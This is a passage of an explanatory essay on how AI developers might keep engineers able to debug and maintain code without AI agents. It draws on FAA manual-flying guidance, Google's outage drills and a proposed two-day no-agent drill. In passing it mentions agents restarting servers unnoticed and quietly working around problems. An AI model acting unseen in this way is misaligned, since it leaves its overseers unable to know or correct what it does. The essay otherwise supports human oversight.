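The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants pilots to practise flying by hand on ordinary flights as well as in simulators. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to do this when conditions permit and, at least periodically, for a whole departure and arrival. Captains decide when it is sensible, based on factors such as the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds that airlines may weaken pilots' manual skills by requiring too much automation.

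Both documents are only advice, but US rules require airlines to train pilots in some manual manoeuvres, including flying with unreliable airspeed readings and recovering from a stall, the two problems the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle.

The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. That is sensible, but it gives AI developers no figure to copy. As a rough guide, Casner and colleagues conclude from earlier research that well-learned hand-eye skills need only occasional practice, while thinking skills need more frequent practice however well people learned them. Under US rules, a pilot without passengers can still fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which takes more thought, after six months. Debugging is almost entirely a thinking skill, so an engineer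 who works without AI agents only once or twice a year is probably not practising enough.

There is little public evidence on whether the FAA's advice has worked. Airlines do not publish their policies, and according to a US Department of Transportation notice, the FAA needed an anonymous survey to learn how they had responded to the 2017 recommendations.

The simulator test by Casner and colleagues also leaves it unclear whether practice helps. During arrivals and approaches, pilots who had recently practised flying by hand did not do significantly better than those who had not, but there were only 16 pilots and most of them flew well anyway. Practice might have made more difference to navigation, where the pilots did badly, but the test could not measure this because none of them ever practised navigating by the old radio equipment without the computer's route to refer to.

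Casner and colleagues note that airlines also expect crews to check the flight computer's starting point for the descent with a rough calculation of their own. With almost no extra effort, an engineer could similarly guess what caused a fault before reading the agent's diagnosis.

Some surgeons want to copy the aviation approach. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that trainees keep the ability to work without AI and that their teachers periodically assess that ability. AI developers would find the assessment most useful, since they have so far relied on asking engineers how much they feel their skills have declined.

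### Deliberate outages at Google

Google has rehearsed disasters since 2006 in an exercise called DiRT, short for disaster recovery testing. Teams have to cope with the loss of data centres, offices and key people. In 2012 Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, described an exercise in which a data centre lost power and needed a large amount of diesel for its generators. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where to find it, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. Staff at an AI developer with thousands of pages of agent-written documentation could easily have the same trouble finding the procedure they need.

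Google's Chubby service, which helps other programs coordinate, failed so rarely that teams built systems as if it never would. Its engineers began to take it down on purpose in any quarter when it had not failed enough by itself, so that teams would find and fix those systems.

An AI developer could do the same with its agents. Even an hour's outage might reveal that an agent had been restarting servers unnoticed, as in the earlier example, or that a release could not go out without an agent's approval. But an outage that short would be a poor test of people's skills, as Claude's real outages were.

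These exercises evidently expose problems. But the published accounts come mostly from people who ran them, and no one can know what outages Google would have had without the exercises.

### What engineers do on their own

Engineers at AI developers seem mostly to decide for themselves whether to practice without agents, as did the few in Anthropic's 2025 study who did some tasks without Claude. Anthropic wrote in that study that it was examining how to support its staff's professional development and considering how to retrain them. It expected to share more concrete plans in 2026.

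The most detailed advice comes from Addy Osmani of the Claude Code team, who recommends writing some code without an agent every week. He also recommends that engineers list the skills they have stopped practising each month and decide which are worth keeping, as IT之家's *Anthropic 工程师警告：AI 越准人类越容易丧失独立思考能力* reports. The monthly list is a good idea because no one has time to keep up every skill. An engineer might stop practising chart-making but keep practising how to trace a memory fault.

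*Don't Outsource the Learning* (Osmani) advises engineers who work with agents to write two or three sentences about the likely cause of a problem before asking for a fix. According to Clubic, they should do this even if the guess is bad, because it is hard to think of another solution after reading a well-written answer. *Agentic Skill Decay* (Osmani, 2026) also suggests that newcomers predict what might fail and sometimes work through a problem by hand.

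Writing down a guess before the agent diagnoses a fault fits the results of Shen and Tamkin's trial, where people who asked the assistant about concepts and fixed their own errors scored almost as well as those without AI. But the advice doesn't rest on a direct test. The practice takes little time, so engineers are more likely to keep it up under a deadline than an afternoon of manual coding. However, an engineer who writes down a guess and then lets the agent do the rest practises only the start of a diagnosis.

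Osmani doesn't expect engineers to remember a whole codebase. IT之家 reports that the Claude Code team uses AI to rebuild its understanding of a piece of code when it needs to. This is efficient, but the team couldn't do it if it lost access to the AI.

A developer could design its tools to ask users for their own ideas first. Semafor's *Jack Clark* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark said chatbots might one day withhold an answer until users contribute ideas, though this was not in the company's product plans. Semafor points out that customers would probably dislike it. A company has more say over its own staff, so it could make its debugging agent ask engineers for a guess before it answers, except in an emergency.

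Some measures spread knowledge between people without preserving manual skill. Fortune (2026) reports that the Claude Code team introduced hackathons and pair-programming lunches after working with agents started to feel lonely. Fiona Fung, the team's engineering director, said she learned something whenever she watched a colleague work. But the lunches are for sharing ways to use Claude Code, so they don't show whether anyone could work without it.

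### A two-day drill

A company could test whether its engineers can still take over by removing one team's agents for two days. Suppose the team has ten engineers who maintain the software that serves a model to customers. The company blocks their access to every AI model, because Shen and Tamkin's early runs showed that asking people not to use AI is not enough. The engineers know that a drill will happen that quarter, but not when. Another team keeps its agents and stands by in case customers are affected.

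On Tuesday, each engineer gets four planted faults and up to 90 minutes to find the cause of each. Two are in a copy of an old program that people wrote and have hardly changed since, and two are in a copy of a program that agents built. On Wednesday morning, each engineer has to explain a service they recently changed. rlsutter's *Cognitive surrender is a management problem* proposes this test for promotions. The team spends the rest of Wednesday on whatever maintenance comes in.

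| Task | What the company measures | What a worse result than last time suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Find faults in the old program | Minutes to the right cause | Skill fade |
| Find faults in the agent-built program | Minutes to the right cause | Missing knowledge, if times for the old program have not changed |
| Explain a recently changed service | Correct answers to ten questions | Missing knowledge |
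| Do a day's maintenance | Jobs finished as a share of jobs that came in | Too much code |

The company repeats the drill six months later and compares the results. Half the team gets fault set A first and set B second, and the other half gets them in the opposite order. This way, nobody sees the same fault twice, and any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out.

Exercises need new faults because engineers can learn to handle familiar ones without getting better at the job. The FAA warns that many manual flying exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure pilots' underlying skill. In a flight simulator study, Landman (2018) found that unpredictable and varied training prepared pilots better for unexpected situations. Organisers could take faults from other teams' real incidents, or have an agent plant them so that even the organisers don't know where they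 are.

With ten engineers, the drill could detect only a large decline. Suppose that times for a given kind of fault typically differ from the average by a factor of two in either direction, and that each drill yields 20 measured times per program. On a logarithmic scale, the 95% margin of error for the change between drills is then about 1.96 × ln 2 × √(2/20) = 0.43, which corresponds to a factor of 1.5. Engineers would therefore have to become about 50% slower before the company could be fairly sure that the change was not due to chance. To detect a 20% slowdown, it would need more than 100 times per program from each drill, or over 50 engineers, which it could get by running the same drill with several teams.

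The maintenance result is easier to interpret. If 40 jobs come in on Wednesday and the team finishes 16, the backlog grows by 24. At that rate, it would reach 1,440 after 60 working days, or about three months. The true figure would probably be lower, because a company without agents would write less new code and so create fewer faults. But a team that can do only two-fifths of its maintenance has too much code to maintain without agents, however skilled its engineers are.

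A first drill held now could not show how much skill engineers have already lost, because there would be no earlier drill to compare it with. The company may have records of how long faults took to fix in 2024, but those were different faults, and some of the people who fixed them will have left.

A two-day test could also underestimate or overestimate how well the team would manage without agents for three months. Rusty engineers may be much faster by the following week. But they know that their agents will be back on Thursday, and other teams' agents are still looking after shared systems. A good result may depend on two veterans. Google's exercises suggest declaring those two unavailable and seeing how the other eight manage.

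### What practice would cost

Two drills a year would take four of an engineer's 240 working days, or 1.7% of their time. Two hours of manual work a week would take another 5%, but would reduce output by less than that, because the engineers would still be fixing real bugs. If agents make them twice as fast, they would lose the amount of work they could do in one hour with agents each week.

Developers racing each other would find it hard to give up even 5% of their engineers' time for practice. If engineers' time were all that limited progress, a developer that did so would fall about two and a half weeks behind a rival over a year. It would start losing ground at once, but the practice would help only if its agents failed and no substitute model could do the job. Each company therefore has a reason to leave practice to the others. A regulator could remove that reason by requiring the same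 drills of every developer, much as the FAA requires every US airline to train pilots in stall recovery.

Practice may also feel pointless while agents are reliable. In TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'*, Osmani expects unused skills to disappear "probably faster than you might guess". But engineers won't notice the loss if they never need the skills. Osmani also mentions the pressure to ship quickly and move on. A company that promotes people for the number of changes they submit in effect discourages practice. rlsutter suggests that companies stop using that number as a main criterion for senior promotions and ask whether engineers can explain their systems without AI.

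Even if the agents are never withdrawn, practice may help engineers catch their mistakes. In the test by Casner and colleagues, pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without steering guidance. An engineer who debugs by hand for two hours a week will probably pay closer attention during those hours, and may notice something odd that an agent has been working around.

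### A small core that people understand

A developer could instead keep only part of its code simple enough for its staff to maintain without agents. This core would contain what the company needs to survive without them, such as the programs that serve models to customers, control access to the weights, save and restore training runs and return a service to its previous version. Agents could still help write the core, but the company would accept a change only after at least two people could explain it without AI. It would reject code that was too complicated for them, even if that code ran faster. These limits would not apply to the rest of the code.

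A large company may well lose less work by having a small group look after the core code by hand than by keeping every engineer in practice. As an invented example, if 1,000 engineers each work by hand for two hours a week at half their usual speed, the company loses as much work as 25 engineers would do. If 30 people look after the core by hand, also at half speed, it loses the work of 15. The loss from keeping everyone in practice grows with the number of engineers, while the loss from the core group depends mainly on how much code is in the core. If the core needed 60 people, the company would lose the work of 30, which is more than it would lose by keeping everyone in practice.

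The core also limits how much code the engineers would have to maintain, which practice can't do. If the core were a tenth of the code in the earlier calculation, it would need 600 days of maintenance a year, which three of the ten engineers could manage. The other seven could help repair the rest or switch it off. The team would also have decided what to save before an emergency began.

In the example of the servers that filled up, a change had stopped them from clearing old conversations. Someone would have had to understand that change before it went in. That person might still have approved it, but when the servers began to fail, at least two people would have known about the change, and finding it might have taken minutes instead of days.

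Keeping the core small would be difficult because teams would want their own programs on the list. Engineers facing deadlines would also be tempted to approve agents' changes without reading them. The core might also depend on a program outside it without anyone realising. A company could check for this by starting the core in a test environment with everything else switched off and seeing whether it still answers a customer's request.

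The other weakness is that few people would know the core. If 30 engineers look after it and ten leave, the company loses a third of the people who could take over. It would have to bring in new people regularly, including graduates who have always worked with agents, and let them find and fix bugs by hand even when an agent could do it in a minute.
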